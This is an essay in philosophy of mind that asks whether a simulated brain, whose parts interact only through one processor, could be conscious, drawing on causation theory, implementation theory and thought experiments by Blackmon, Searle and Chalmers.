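# Can a simulation be conscious if its parts interact only through a single source?

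## What does it mean for the parts of a simulation to interact through a single source?

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates, in small time steps, how a brain's cells would change. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether a sufficiently detailed simulation would have experiences. Much of the dispute is about whether silicon could do what living tissue does, but a less familiar part is about how the simulated cells affect one another. Neurons in a brain act on one another, whereas in a computer a processor reads the stored numbers that represent the neurons and replaces them with new ones. If someone only plays back a recording of a brain's activity, the recording sets the state of every neuron. Some writers conclude that simulated neurons do not truly interact, and that whatever consciousness the original brain had is therefore missing.

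Machines that fit the phrase "a single source" can respond very differently when someone interferes with them, so judging that argument requires some care with the phrase.

In this debate, consciousness means having experience. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) says there is "something it is like" to be a conscious system. Its examples are the feeling of a scraped knee, the visual experience of colour and the taste of chocolate.

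Functionalism is the view that what makes something a particular mental state is what it does within a system, not what the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses pain as its example. Bodily injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to produce the belief that something is wrong, the desire for it to stop, and wincing or moaning. On this view, any creature with a state that plays this role is in pain, whether that state occurs in neurons or silicon.

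Computational functionalism is the more specific view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness. Butlin (2026), in *Consciousness and AI*, observes that even this view does not settle whether ordinary computers can be conscious, since some kinds of computation, such as analog computation, do not run on them. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, points out that functionalists who don't accept the computational version can hold that some causal relations matter to the mind without being computational. So a functionalist could grant that a program has the right abstract structure and still think that the way a processor moves data around might prevent consciousness.

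Simulation also differs from implementation. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) say that a computer simulates a brain when an observer interprets the computer's states as states of the brain, for example by reading an array of numbers as voltages across cell membranes. They define implementation as the relation between a physical system and a computation that the system really carries out. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) says that the causal structure of the system must mirror the formal structure of the computation. One machine can simulate a brain because its users interpret it that way, and also implement some computation regardless of how they interpret it.

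### How a processor runs a simulated network

Programs that simulate networks of neurons usually advance in fixed time steps. *Communication Sparsity in Distributed Spiking Neural Network Simulations to Improve Scalability* divides each step into two phases. In the computation phase, the program recalculates every neuron's voltage, and any neuron whose voltage reaches a threshold fires a spike. In the exchange phase, the program delivers each spike to the neurons that receive it, which changes their voltages. A step is often 0.1 milliseconds, according to *neuroAIx-Framework*, so one second of simulated activity takes 10,000 steps.

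In each round, the processor reads the stored state, computes the new state and writes it back. There is enough of this reading and writing to be an engineering problem. *Reducing the computational footprint for real-time BCPNN learning*, a paper on simulating a learning rule for synapses, avoids much of it by using formulas that let the program update a synapse only when a spike arrives. A processor still computes each of those updates.

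Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, contrasts artificial neurons with those in a brain. A neuron in a brain releases neurotransmitters that directly change the state of its neighbours. The numbers that represent an artificial neuron don't directly change the numbers that represent its neighbours. They stay in memory until the processor fetches them, alters them and stores them again.

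"Single" is a slight idealisation, because large simulations spread their neurons over many processors, which have to reach the same step before they exchange spikes. Even then, a simulated neuron changes only when some processor rewrites its numbers, so the neurons still don't act on each other directly.

### One cycle, four machines

A very small network is enough to show what the route does and doesn't change. Take two units, A and B, each of which is either 0 or 1. At every step A takes the value B had, and B takes the opposite of the value A had:

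next A = B
next B = not A

With A's state written first, the network goes from 00 to 01, then 11, then 10, and then back to 00. Each unit depends on the other, so this is about the simplest form of mutual influence. Kanai and Ma use nearly the same network, but theirs also has an outside input that determines whether the second unit copies the first or takes its opposite. When the input is held at 1, the second unit always takes the opposite, which gives exactly the rules used here.

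There are at least four ways to build it.

In the wired version, A and B are two electronic units connected by a wire in each direction. A copies the signal it receives from B, and B flips the signal it receives from A. A shared clock sets when both units change, so in one sense even these units have a common source. But the clock sets only the timing, and each unit's new state depends on the signal from the other.

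In the processor version, A and B are two memory cells with no wire between them. A processor goes through the same routine at every step:

1. Load the contents of both cells into registers, the small stores inside the processor.
2. Compute the new A from the old B, and the new B from the old A.
3. Store the two results in the two cells.

The order matters. If a programmer overwrites A first and then computes B from the new A, the machine goes from 00 to 01 and then alternates between 10 and 01 forever. Real simulators have to avoid the same mistake. In *ANNarchy*, a tool for generating neural simulations, each step passes on the results of the previous step before updating the neurons.

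The tape version also has two cells, but a tape reader sets them. The tape holds the recorded sequence 00, 01, 11, 10 in a loop, and at each step the reader copies the next state into the cells. A replay drives the parts of a system through a recorded sequence of states in this way.

The dial version has a single pointer with four positions, numbered 0 to 3, instead of separate cells. A motor moves the pointer forward one position per step. A counts as 1 when the pointer is at position 2 or 3, and B counts as 1 when it is at position 1 or 2. In order, the positions give A and B the values 00, 01, 11, 10.

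When left to run, the four machines produce the same states in the same order, so nobody could tell them apart by watching A and B. Their differences appear only under an intervention, which forces one variable to a chosen value to see what else changes. An intervention reveals a counterfactual, a fact about what the system would have done had its state or input been different. For example, an experimenter could wait until the state is 11 and then force A to 0.

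| Version | Next state if left alone | Next state after the experimenter forces A to 0 | What the experimenter has to alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wired units | 10 | 11 | Unit A |
| Two cells and a processor | 10 | 11 | Cell A |
| Tape | 10 | 10 | Cell A |
| Dial | 10 | 11 | The pointer, which also fixes B |

With the wired units, when the experimenter changes A from 1 to 0, B receives a 0 instead of a 1, so it becomes 1 instead of 0. B then passes the change back to A, which is 1 two steps after the intervention when it would have been 0. The disturbed network runs 01, 11, 10, 00, where the undisturbed one would have run 11, 10, 00, 01, and it stays one step behind from then on.

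The processor version does all of this too, provided the experimenter times her change correctly. If she changes cell A after the processor has loaded the old value, the processor writes its result over her change and the cycle continues unchanged, because during that part of the step the processor uses the value in the register. If she changes A before the load, the processor picks up the new value and the consequences match those in the wired machine step for step. The match holds in every state, since flipping A always flips the next value of B, and flipping B always flips the next value of A. Kanai and Ma reach the same result for their own register machine, though they set aside any suggestion that so small a network is conscious.

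Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) earlier compared wired networks with computers that imitate them, in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*. Both systems in each pair are built from simple two-state units, and one is a basic stored-program computer that simulates the other with full functional equivalence.

On the tape machine, the experimenter's change lasts only until the next frame arrives, when the reader writes 10 into the cells as it would have done anyway. Forcing B would make no lasting difference either. The values of A and B still follow a pattern, but the explanation for it lies in whatever network produced the recording.

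The dial also gives 11, as the wired units do, but only if the experimenter turns the pointer to the right position. The instruction "force A to 0" doesn't specify which position that is, because A is 0 at both position 0 and position 1. If she turns the pointer back to position 1, B keeps its value and the motor next moves the pointer to 11. If she turns it to position 0, she changes B as well, and the next state is 01. The dial has no separate part for A that she could change without touching B, as she could with two cells.

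### What the phrase "a single source" covers

The wired units interact directly, because one part changes another without a separate mechanism that reads the first and rewrites the second. Each of the other machines could count as a system run from one source, but they have little else in common.

In the processor version, the interaction between cells A and B is mediated, meaning that A affects B only because a shared mechanism reads and writes both. If the processor halts, neither cell changes again. Campero and colleagues similarly describe a system simulated on a conventional computer as causally mediated by components such as its central processor. But the influences remain separable, since a programmer could delete the instruction that makes B depend on A without removing A's dependence on B.

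It is less clear how sharp the line is between direct and mediated interaction. A hardware designer could give each unit its own small processor, or let one processor serve ten units. In *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, Shiller coins "enbrainment" for the degree to which dedicated pieces of hardware carry out the major parts of an algorithm. The wired units have a high degree of enbrainment and the shared processor has a low one, and real machines can fall at many points between them.

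The tape is a common source without feedback. It sets the state of every part regardless of the states the parts are in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives a natural example of the same thing. A rock lies in the morning sun and its temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we label those temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1, the rock seems to behave like a device that keeps flipping its own state. But the sun causes the rock to reach T+1, not the rock's being at T. In the evening, the same rock at the same temperature might well cool instead.

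The dial is a combined state, in which one physical quantity encodes the states of all the parts at once, so no part has its own piece of matter. Shiller's earlier paper describes the same arrangement on the scale of a brain. His imaginary Number Mapper has a register that holds one very large number for the brain's total state. Two other registers hold numbers for all sensory input and for the resulting behaviour. At each cycle, the machine looks up the brain and sensory numbers in a table to find the next brain number and the behaviour. Because the numbering is arbitrary, no digit belongs to a particular neuron. A neuron counts as firing when the brain register holds any of the enormously many numbers assigned to brain states in which that neuron fires.

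The dial needed only a motor, but the Number Mapper needs a table, and Kanai and Ma's outside input shows why. When the input is 1, the dial can step forward. When the input is 0, the two units swap values, so 01 becomes 10, 10 becomes 01, and the other two states stay the same. A motor that only steps forward cannot do that. The dial would need a table with eight entries, giving the next position for each of its four positions under each of the two inputs. Each additional two-state unit doubles the number of states. With 300 units there are about 2 × 10^90 states, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe, and a brain has billions of neurons. Shiller accepts that nobody could build the machine. He uses it to test ideas about what a part is.

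Changing the input also shows that the small example makes the tape seem more like the network than it is. Suppose someone made the recording with the input at 1 and then switches the input to 0 when the state is 11. The wired units and the processor version stay at 11, as the rules require. The tape goes to 10, because the recording contains nothing about what the network would have done under the other input. Kanai and Ma's definition of implementation requires the machine to match the computation across the range of inputs and disturbances, so a single recorded run is not enough.

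Which arrangement a machine has can depend on which physical thing someone identifies as A. If the experimenter ignores the tape machine's cells and winds the loop back by one frame, the cycle falls one step behind, just as it did when she turned the dial. If someone attaches to the dial a lamp that lights whenever A is 1, forcing the lamp off doesn't affect the next position, just as forcing a cell changed nothing on the tape machine. Shiller uses the term "carving" for a scheme for dividing a system into parts and reading its physical condition as the states of those parts. The wired units have one obvious carving. The dial can also be carved into A and B, though nothing in its construction suggests doing so.

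The hardware doesn't determine which of these cases we have either. The same chip and the same two memory cells could run the processor version or play back the tape. In both cases, one processor writes every value that A and B take. In the processor version, what it writes to B depends on what it just read from A, while during playback it depends on a file. A third program could make the chip a dial by keeping a single number in one register and looking up the next number in a table.

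## Why might a single generating source rule out consciousness?

The single-source argument starts from the fact that one processor writes every value in a simulated brain, whether it calculates those values or copies them from a recording:

1. The original brain's consciousness depended on its parts acting on one another.
2. In the simulation, one source produces the state of every part.
3. Having a common source is not the same as interacting.
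4. So the simulation lacks something that the original's consciousness depended on.

Some defenders of conscious simulations accept a form of premise 1. Kanai and Ma hold that if consciousness is computational, the relevant variables must constrain one another, and disturbing the system would reveal those constraints. They also think that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious should identify the causal structure it lacks. An opponent can answer that it lacks mutual interaction. The two sides can therefore agree that mutual interaction matters and still disagree about whether a simulation has it.

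Premise 3 is true, but it doesn't entail the conclusion. Things with a common source can still affect each other, as two sisters with the same parents do when they quarrel. The argument also has to show that the source alone determines each part's state, so that no part's state makes any difference to another's.

### Blackmon's master computer

Blackmon (2010) describes such a source in a thought experiment in *Minds and Material Composition*. He begins with a brain having a brief experience and moves one neuron a few inches away from the rest, while a link carries its signals. The distance could be miles, because fibre-optic cable carries signals much faster than nerves do. A device at each end could store neurotransmitters and release them on command.

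Blackmon then replaces the link with a master computer, with a control filament running to each neuron. The computer takes no input. It signals each neuron at the right moment, so that all of them fire just as they would have in the intact brain. The neurons do not trigger each other, and the computer need be no more complex than the cylinder of a music box. Blackmon calls the result a de-integrated brain.

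He distinguishes between a pattern of activation, meaning which neurons fire and when, and a spread of activation, which requires signals to pass between neurons. The de-integrated brain has the pattern but not the spread, so whether it has the experience depends on whether the pattern is enough.

If the pattern of firing is enough, the neurons could be scattered between Mars and Venus and still have the experience. If the computer also controlled a spare neuron that fired exactly as one of the originals does, two collections that share all but one of their neurons would each have the experience. The computer isn't needed either, since neurons in different people's heads will sometimes happen to fire in the right pattern, and those collections would have experiences too. Blackmon calls this a bizarre, though limited, form of panpsychism. He doesn't treat it as a refutation, because it involves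 no contradiction and the alternatives may be just as strange.

If consciousness instead requires that the neurons' signals come from many sources, then whether an experience occurs depends on something that makes no difference to any neuron, because a neuron responds to a signal in the same way wherever it came from. Blackmon compares this to a woman in San Francisco who becomes a widow when her husband dies in New York, without any change in her body. He also imagines the neurons back in their usual places, with barriers between them and a computer driving each one. The computer removes the barriers and stops its signals at the same instant. If consciousness requires many sources, the person wakes up, although no neuron has done anything different. Blackmon thinks this looks like magic unless someone can show that physical differences between the signals are relevant.

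He concludes that a mind is more than its material, not that a common source rules out consciousness. He speculates that experience resides in the signals as well as the neurons, or even in the signals alone, in which case thought would be "pure energy, appropriately channeled".

I think the second half of this dilemma is weaker than the first.

The two brains match neuron for neuron, but they differ as whole systems. If a surgeon disables one neuron in the intact brain, its neighbours fire differently, while in the de-integrated brain they keep firing as before. This is a physical difference in how the neurons affect each other, not in the neurons themselves, and functionalism is a view about whole systems. Blackmon's case leaves unexplained why the difference should matter to experience while no neuron is disabled.

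### Spots of light and common causes

Premise 3 draws on an older idea in the philosophy of causation. In one example, a lamp rotates in the middle of a circular building, and a spot of light moves around the wall. The lamp produces every position of the spot, though each position may seem to lead to the next.

In *Causality without Counterfactuals*, Salmon (1994) uses this example to distinguish causal processes from pseudo-processes. A pulse of light travelling from the lamp to the wall is a causal process. If someone puts a red filter in its path, the pulse turns red and stays red until it reaches the wall. The moving spot is a pseudo-process. A red filter held at the wall turns the spot red there, but the spot is white again once it moves past the filter. Salmon calls such a change a mark, and his earlier theory counted a process as causal if it could transmit one. The Stanford Encyclopedia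 of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* traces the distinction to Hans Reichenbach, who noticed that a spot on a large and distant enough wall can move faster than light. This doesn't violate relativity, because the spot is not a causal process.

On the single-source argument, the states of a simulated brain are like the positions of the spot. Reichenbach's principle of the common cause explains why they could still seem connected. Suppose a marquee controller signals two bulbs half the time, and each bulb independently lights with probability 0.9 when it gets the signal and never lights otherwise. Each bulb is on 45% of the time. If they were unrelated, both would be on about 20% of the time, but in fact both are on 40.5% of the time. Among the occasions when the controller sends the signal, the correlation disappears:

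P(A and B | signal) = 0.81 = P(A | signal) × P(B | signal)

Philosophers say that the common cause "screens off" one bulb from the other, but an intermediate cause can also screen off its own cause from its effect. If A affects B only through C, someone who knows the state of C learns nothing more about B from A. So even if a complete description of the processor's registers made the earlier contents of memory irrelevant to predicting what comes next, the processor could still be carrying influence from one memory cell to another.

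Interfering with the parts is more informative. Changing a value in a running program can alter other values later, as it did in the two-unit network. But Salmon's mark test also requires the mark to persist without additional interactions. A stored value affects other values only because the processor keeps intervening, so a proponent of the single-source argument could argue that simulated neurons fail the test.

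Many ordinary causal processes also fail the condition that a process must keep a mark without further interactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites sound waves, which can't exist without interactions in a medium. But dropping the condition lets in pseudo-processes such as a spot of light moving along a wall, since someone who runs alongside with a red filter can keep the spot red.

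If the runner holds up the filter whatever the spot's colour, the colour at one place has no effect on the colour at the next. If she watches the spot and keeps the filter up only when it was red a moment ago, its earlier colour affects its later colour through her. A processor that reads before it writes is like the runner who watches the spot. *Processes, Marks and Light-Spots* also uses a slowly moving spot to argue that a pseudo-process can causally transmit a mark, and counts this against Salmon's theory.

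Salmon gave up the mark test because of an example from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. Someone fits a red lens to the lamp just before the spot reaches a red filter at the wall. The spot turns red at the filter and stays red, but it would have turned red anyway. To exclude this case, Salmon had to add a condition about what would have happened without the filter, but he wanted a theory free of counterfactuals. He turned to Phil Dowe's proposal that causal interactions exchange conserved quantities, such as energy or electric charge. By that standard, a computer and a film projector both contain plenty of causation, so we can't tell from an exchange of energy whether one simulated neuron's state makes a difference to another's.

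### Beisbart on computer hardware

In *Are We Sims?*, Beisbart (2014) examines how computer hardware works in response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. Bostrom argues that if advanced civilisations are likely to arise and run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, most human-like experiences belong to simulated people, and we are probably among them. This assumes that the hardware running such a simulation would have experiences. Beisbart grants that anything with the right structure would be conscious, whatever its material, but he denies that an all-purpose computer acquires that structure by simulating a brain. His argument does not cover special machines with components connected like neurons.

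The computer somewhat resembles the brain. If the program prints the simulated values at each moment, each hardware state that leads to a printed line corresponds to a class of brain states, and the correspondence preserves their order in time. But it matches only whole states, not their individual parts. A small change in one simulated part may correspond to widely different hardware states, because programs don't always store a variable in the same place.

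Even when each simulated object has a fixed storage place, the immediate causes of what is stored there differ from those in the system being simulated. Beisbart's example is a simulation of particles that exert forces on each other. A particle's position depends on where all the particles were a moment earlier and on the forces they exert. The register that holds this position gets its value from a few other registers, perhaps through an addition. That value also depends on the hardware that stores the program, which has no counterpart among the particles. In a later discussion of whether a virtual cat is a real object, *Virtual Realism* (Beisbart 2019) adds that general-purpose computers usually have few processors and reserve none for a particular simulated object.

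Beisbart then presents a dilemma. If a computer is conscious only when its hardware is in a state that corresponds to a conscious brain state, then its consciousness depends on a set of states that has no simple description in terms of the hardware. He compares this set to "grue", Nelson Goodman's example of an artificial property that nobody would use to make predictions. If instead only natural properties of the hardware matter, a computer simulating a brain hardly differs from one simulating a galaxy, so if the first is conscious, the second should be too. Beisbart concludes that the computer's resemblance to a brain is too weak to support the simulation argument, though he allows that there could be other reasons to think a computer is conscious.

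The argument from immediate causes is weaker than it seems, because brains also have intermediate steps between one part and another. A neuron's voltage changes because ions cross its membrane, and a neighbour's firing comes several steps earlier in the causal chain. Computers are unusual in sending so many influences through the same few components under the control of a stored program.

A functionalist can also resist the comparison with galaxies. The two programs make different stored values depend on one another, which affects how the machine would respond if someone changed a value. This dependence is a physical fact about the machine, even if it can't be described briefly in terms of circuits. Beisbart says in a note that the brain and the computer don't carry out the same computation part by part, at least if we have to divide both into natural components, and much of his case depends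 on that qualification.

### A strong version and a weak version

The single-source argument has a strong and a weak version. On the strong version, simulated parts do not affect one another at all, like Blackmon's isolated neurons. On the weak version, like the parts of Beisbart's computer, they do interact, but not in the way consciousness needs. The weak version therefore requires an account of which kind of interaction consciousness needs, and why.

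Writers on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's causal power over itself, have come close to the strong version. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that a simulation specifies no causal structure because it is virtual. *Consciousness* (2014) also calls a simulated brain virtual, but adds that the computer running it is as real as the brain. We can then ask how the computer's memory cells affect one another.

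The neuroscientist Shawn Mikula proposed an extreme example that fits the strong version, a film of neural activity, in the forum discussion *Shawn Mikula on Brain Preservation Protocols and Extensions* (Brain Preservation Foundation, 2015). The film would show whether each of a brain's 100 billion neurons fires during each millisecond of one second. Each millisecond would be an image with one pixel per neuron, about 333,000 pixels on a side, and the 1,000 images would play in a loop. Mikula found it absurd that this animation could be conscious, and took this as evidence that reproducing neural activity isn't enough for consciousness.

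Another participant replied that deleting a pixel from one frame would leave the next frame unchanged. Mikula suggested adding the missing dependence by defining each pixel as a function of the previous frame. But a further reply pointed out that describing the same animation differently doesn't change its physics. Actually calculating each frame from the previous one would be a different process, which one participant thought might produce consciousness.

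Mikula accepted that voltages in a computer's memory cause one another to change. He objected that the overall pattern of causes is very different from a brain's, though he thought another kind of computer might reproduce the brain's pattern. The animation gives little support to this weak version of the objection, because the animation lacks even the causal dependence that he accepted in the computer.

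The same contrast can arise between two programs. In *A Refutation of the Lewis-Stalnaker Analysis of Counterfactuals*, Arvan imagines two simulated worlds, one in which a programmer has set every pixel of every frame separately and one whose code contains general laws. Both could show exactly the same events, and nobody inside could tell them apart. Suppose that in both worlds a man stands next to a live wire without touching it. Arvan thinks that in the frame-by-frame world there is no answer to what would have happened if he had touched it, because nothing in the program connects touching the wire with getting a shock. In the other world, the program can calculate the result from a law about electricity.

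The strong version is much harder to apply to a running program of the second kind. If Jones touches the wire, the program uses the wire's simulated voltage to calculate what happens to him, and if the voltage were zero, the same code would leave him unharmed. Someone could still insist that only the processor acts, much as occasionalists held that God is "the one and only true cause" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But they would have to explain why the wire's voltage doesn't count as affecting Jones when changing it changes what the processor does to him.

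## Does a processor that carries every signal prevent simulated parts from affecting each other?

Whether the wire's voltage affects Jones depends on what causation is. The philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed an interventionist account, on which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The account suits this dispute because it applies the same way to neurons, memory cells and marks on paper.

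The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer to show how two things can occur together without one causing the other. A drop in air pressure lowers the barometer's reading and also brings on a storm, so low readings and storms go together. But moving the needle by hand doesn't affect the weather, so the reading doesn't cause the storm.

An intervention on X may reach Y only through X. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether memory cell A in the two-unit network affects the next value of cell B. Woodward's conditions then come to this:

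1. Her probe alone fixes the value of A, whatever the processor last wrote there.
2. The probe has no other route to B. If it leaked current into cell B as well, she would learn nothing about A. A drug trial goes wrong in the same way when taking the pill helps patients only through a placebo effect.
3. Nothing that sets off the probe also affects B by another route.
4. The other causes of B, including the stored program, stay as they were.

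Flipping either cell before the processor loads it can meet all four conditions, and as we saw, each flip changes the other cell's next value, so the cells affect each other. On the tape machine they don't, because the tape sets the values of both cells, just as air pressure sets the readings of two barometers.

The strong version of the single-source argument is therefore right about recordings and wrong about running programs.

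A and the processor both caused the change in B. Halting the processor would also change what B does next, so the processor passes the interventionist test too. But the interventionist account allows an effect to have more than one cause, so the processor's role doesn't show that A only gave it something to read. Similarly, a doorbell rings both because someone pressed the button and because current flowed through the wire.

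An opponent could prefer a process theory like Salmon's and Dowe's, which ties causation to conserved quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a simple theory of this kind doesn't count omissions as causes, so a gardener who fails to water a plant doesn't cause its death. Some memory cells store 1 as an electric charge and 0 as the absence of one, and a process theorist might deny that A's being 0 ever causes B to become 1. The same reasoning would rule out much of the causation in the brain. Some neurons inhibit their neighbours, and when one stops firing, a neighbour may start, though nothing passes between them at that moment.

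Interventionism doesn't reduce causation to anything simpler, since an intervention is itself a cause. Someone who thinks a real cause needs a power of its own can accept these results and still ask whether cell A has such a power.

### Do synapses make the brain's interactions mediated too?

Woodward distinguishes causes from direct causes. X is a direct cause of Y if changing X changes Y while separate interventions hold every other variable in the system fixed. So whether a cause is direct depends on which variables someone has listed.

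If the list contains only the two memory cells, A is a direct cause of B's next value. If it also contains the register into which the processor copies A, A is no longer a direct cause, because flipping A while the register is held at its old value does not change B's next value. This happened when the experimenter changed cell A after the processor had loaded it.

The same is true of neurons. On a list that contains only neurons, the firing of one can directly cause the firing of the next. But if the list also includes the neurotransmitter in the gap between them, and its concentration is held fixed, the first neuron's firing makes no difference to the second. By this definition, even neighbouring neurons affect each other only indirectly once the list is detailed enough.

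This doesn't make a synapse a small processor. The transmitter comes out of one neuron and binds to receptors on the other, so it is natural to treat the transmitter as part of the contact between them rather than as a separate mechanism that reads one and rewrites the other. Unlike a synapse, which serves one connection, a processor serves all of them and does whatever the stored program specifies. Halting the processor therefore cuts every influence at once, while blocking a synapse cuts only one.

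These differences come in degrees, though. In the first stage of Blackmon's thought experiment, an artificial link detects one neuron's signals and releases neurotransmitters onto another. That link reads one part and acts on the next, but hardly anyone would say that it stops the first neuron from affecting the second. It would be strange if a thousand such links preserved the neurons' influence on each other but a single device doing the same work removed it. The single device could still matter for some other reason, but not because the neurons have stopped affecting each other.

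### Why almost any object can seem to run any program

Mutual influence between A and B doesn't show that the machine carries out the same computation as the wired network. To show that, we need an account of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation, and an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows how easily such an account can go wrong.

A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each one. Many also have inputs and outputs. Bishop explains that Putnam, in an appendix to a 1988 book, argued that every open physical system realises every finite-state automaton without inputs, and that functionalism is therefore no foundation for the study of the mind.

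The argument relies on the fact that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. We can divide ten minutes of a rock's history into equal moments and label its states 00, 01, 11 and 10 in order, repeating the sequence every four moments. Under these labels, the rock goes through the two-unit network's cycle without a mistake. With other labels, it would go through the states of any automaton, including one that describes a brain.

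Chalmers replies that the labels cover only what the rock happened to do. To implement the automaton, a system must be one that would reliably make every transition in the rule if it were in the relevant starting state, including transitions that never come up.

But he concedes that Putnam's argument can be repaired for automata without inputs. Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, summarises the repair, which needs only a clock and a knob that nobody turns. Each position of the knob stands for a possible starting state, and each combination of clock time and knob position stands for the state the automaton would have reached by that time from that start. If someone had set the knob differently, the labelled states would have followed the correct sequence from the other starting state. The clock and knob therefore support the counterfactuals, although the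 clock only ticks, the knob stays still, and whoever assigns the labels does all the computing.

In Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, the lesson is that the relation between computations and physical systems needs a better account. Chalmers's own proposal uses what he calls combinatorial-state automata. The state of such an automaton is a list of components instead of a single label, and a rule for each component gives its next value in terms of the whole previous state and any input. A physical system implements the automaton if two conditions hold:

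- Each component corresponds to its own part of the system, normally a distinct region of space.
- From every combination of component values, and under every input, the system would reliably go on to the combination that the rules require.

The two-unit network is a combinatorial-state automaton with two components and four combined states. Both the wired units and the processor version implement it. The processor updates one cell before the other in each cycle, but it still implements the automaton because the physical state between updates need not correspond to any state of the computation. The tape does not implement the automaton because it would not follow its rules from a state that isn't in the recording.

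The dial moves correctly from each of its four positions, so it implements an automaton with four unstructured states. It doesn't implement the automaton with two components, A and B, because it has no separate parts that correspond to them.

A network this small can easily meet the conditions by accident. Each of its four states could lead to any of the four, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible sets of rules, and a set picked at random has one chance in 256 of being right. With a thousand components of ten values each, there are 10^1000 combined states. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary system would satisfy the rules at less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000), so a rock is extremely unlikely to implement a brain-sized automaton by accident.

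### A weighing scale that finds prime numbers

Separate regions are not quite enough. Mallah describes a scale with several weights, each twice as heavy as the one before, which a person can place on separate spots. Suppose the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 grams, so you can work out from the total exactly which of them are on the scale. Someone then labels each pointer position "prime" or "not prime" according to the number of grams it shows. With only the 16-gram and 1-gram weights in place, the pointer shows 17, which is prime. Each weight has its own location, and the label would be right for every combination, but the scale only added the weights, and whoever wrote the labels tested the numbers for primality.

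Mallah's remedy requires that the physical quantity standing for a component reveal no more about the earlier values that produced it than the component's own value does, and that it not reveal the present values of other components. The pointer at 17 breaks the first requirement because it shows where every weight is, which the answer "prime" does not.

The processor version passes. After each step, cell B holds only a 0 or a 1. If B is 1, we can infer from that value and the rules that A was 0, but Mallah allows this kind of inference. The registers briefly contain copies of both cells, but the registers are not the parts that represent A and B. The dial fails again because its single pointer shows the values of both A and B.

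Beisbart's worry about variables that change their storage location is more serious here, because Chalmers assumes that a neuron-by-neuron simulation has a memory location for each neuron. Either the programmer must keep each simulated neuron in one location, which is easy enough, or Chalmers's definition must allow parts to change location.

### Causes inside a virtual machine

Most programs run on a virtual machine, a program that behaves like a computer with its own instructions, rather than directly on hardware. One virtual machine can run inside another, so simulated neurons several layers up may seem too far from the electronics to affect anything.

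Mallah gives a principle that counts against the view that a processor carrying every signal prevents simulated parts from affecting each other. If a physical system implements one computation, and that computation implements a second, then the physical system also implements the second. This is because the labels that connect the hardware to the virtual machine combine with those that connect the virtual machine to the simulated network, forming a single set of labels from hardware to network. If each simulated neuron has its own part of the virtual machine's memory, and each of those parts has its own part of the chip, then each simulated neuron has its own part of the chip.

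In *Virtual machines and consciousness*, Sloman and Chrisley propose to clarify the concept of consciousness by designing and building virtual machines that capture various features of it. This project makes little sense unless events in a virtual machine can cause one another. They seem to do so in a spreadsheet. When an accountant changes a price from 3 to 4, the total goes up. The computer could have stored that 4 in many places and electrical forms, and the total would have gone up by the same amount. Since the total depends on the price, an explanation that mentions the price identifies the cause better than one that mentions a particular pattern of charge.

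One could object that only the charges in the hardware cause anything, and that saying prices in a spreadsheet affect each other is just shorthand. The same objection applies to neurons, which also consist of smaller things that obey physical laws. Integrated information theory has a different reason for looking at the hardware, which the spreadsheet example doesn't address, because the theory measures causal power in the physical units themselves.

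### From a skull full of demons to one demon

The results so far concern whether simulated parts depend on one another, not whether the simulation has experiences. Parts of a traffic simulation also affect one another, and nobody takes this as evidence that it feels something. Chalmers similarly points out that a computer could implement a computation that matches the workings of a stomach without digesting any food. To get from the right computation to consciousness, he needs a further principle. He calls it organisational invariance, and it holds that systems with the same pattern of causal interaction, described in fine enough detail, have the same experiences.

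Ned Block pointed out that the population of China could reproduce the brain's organisation if people passed signals to each other the way neurons do. He thought it bizarre that this would create a group mind. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, replies that it is just as surprising that 10^11 neurons create a mind, and yet they do. Even if Block's intuition is right, it doesn't support the single-source argument, because each person in his example acts separately and nobody carries all the signals.

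John Searle described a brain simulation operated by one person. He was replying to the suggestion that a program would understand Chinese if it reproduced every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese following English instructions to open and shut valves in a huge system of water pipes. Each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse, and the correct Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together would understand anything. In his view, the pipes copy the formal pattern of the firings but not the causal properties by which a brain produces a mind.

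Searle's water-pipe example leaves open whether the pipes affect each other. If the man's instructions determine every valve setting from the incoming Chinese symbols alone, one pipe may have no effect on another. If he has to check where the water is flowing before he turns the next valve, the pipes affect each other through him. Searle would deny that either system understands Chinese, because he objects to any copy that is merely formal. So his example can't show that having one man operate the valves rules out understanding.

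Chalmers addresses exactly this kind of arrangement. Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind*, starts with a Chinese speaker who is looking at a red apple and changes her brain by small steps:

1. Tiny demons replace her neurons one at a time. Each demon takes in signals from its neighbours, works out what the neuron would have done, and signals its neighbours in turn.
2. Eventually billions of demons fill the skull, or work outside it by radio if they don't fit.
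3. Two neighbouring demons give way to one that does both jobs. It records the state of each missing neuron on a slip of paper at that neuron's location.
4. The mergers continue until a single demon dashes around the skull, updating every slip according to the neighbouring slips and the signals from the senses.

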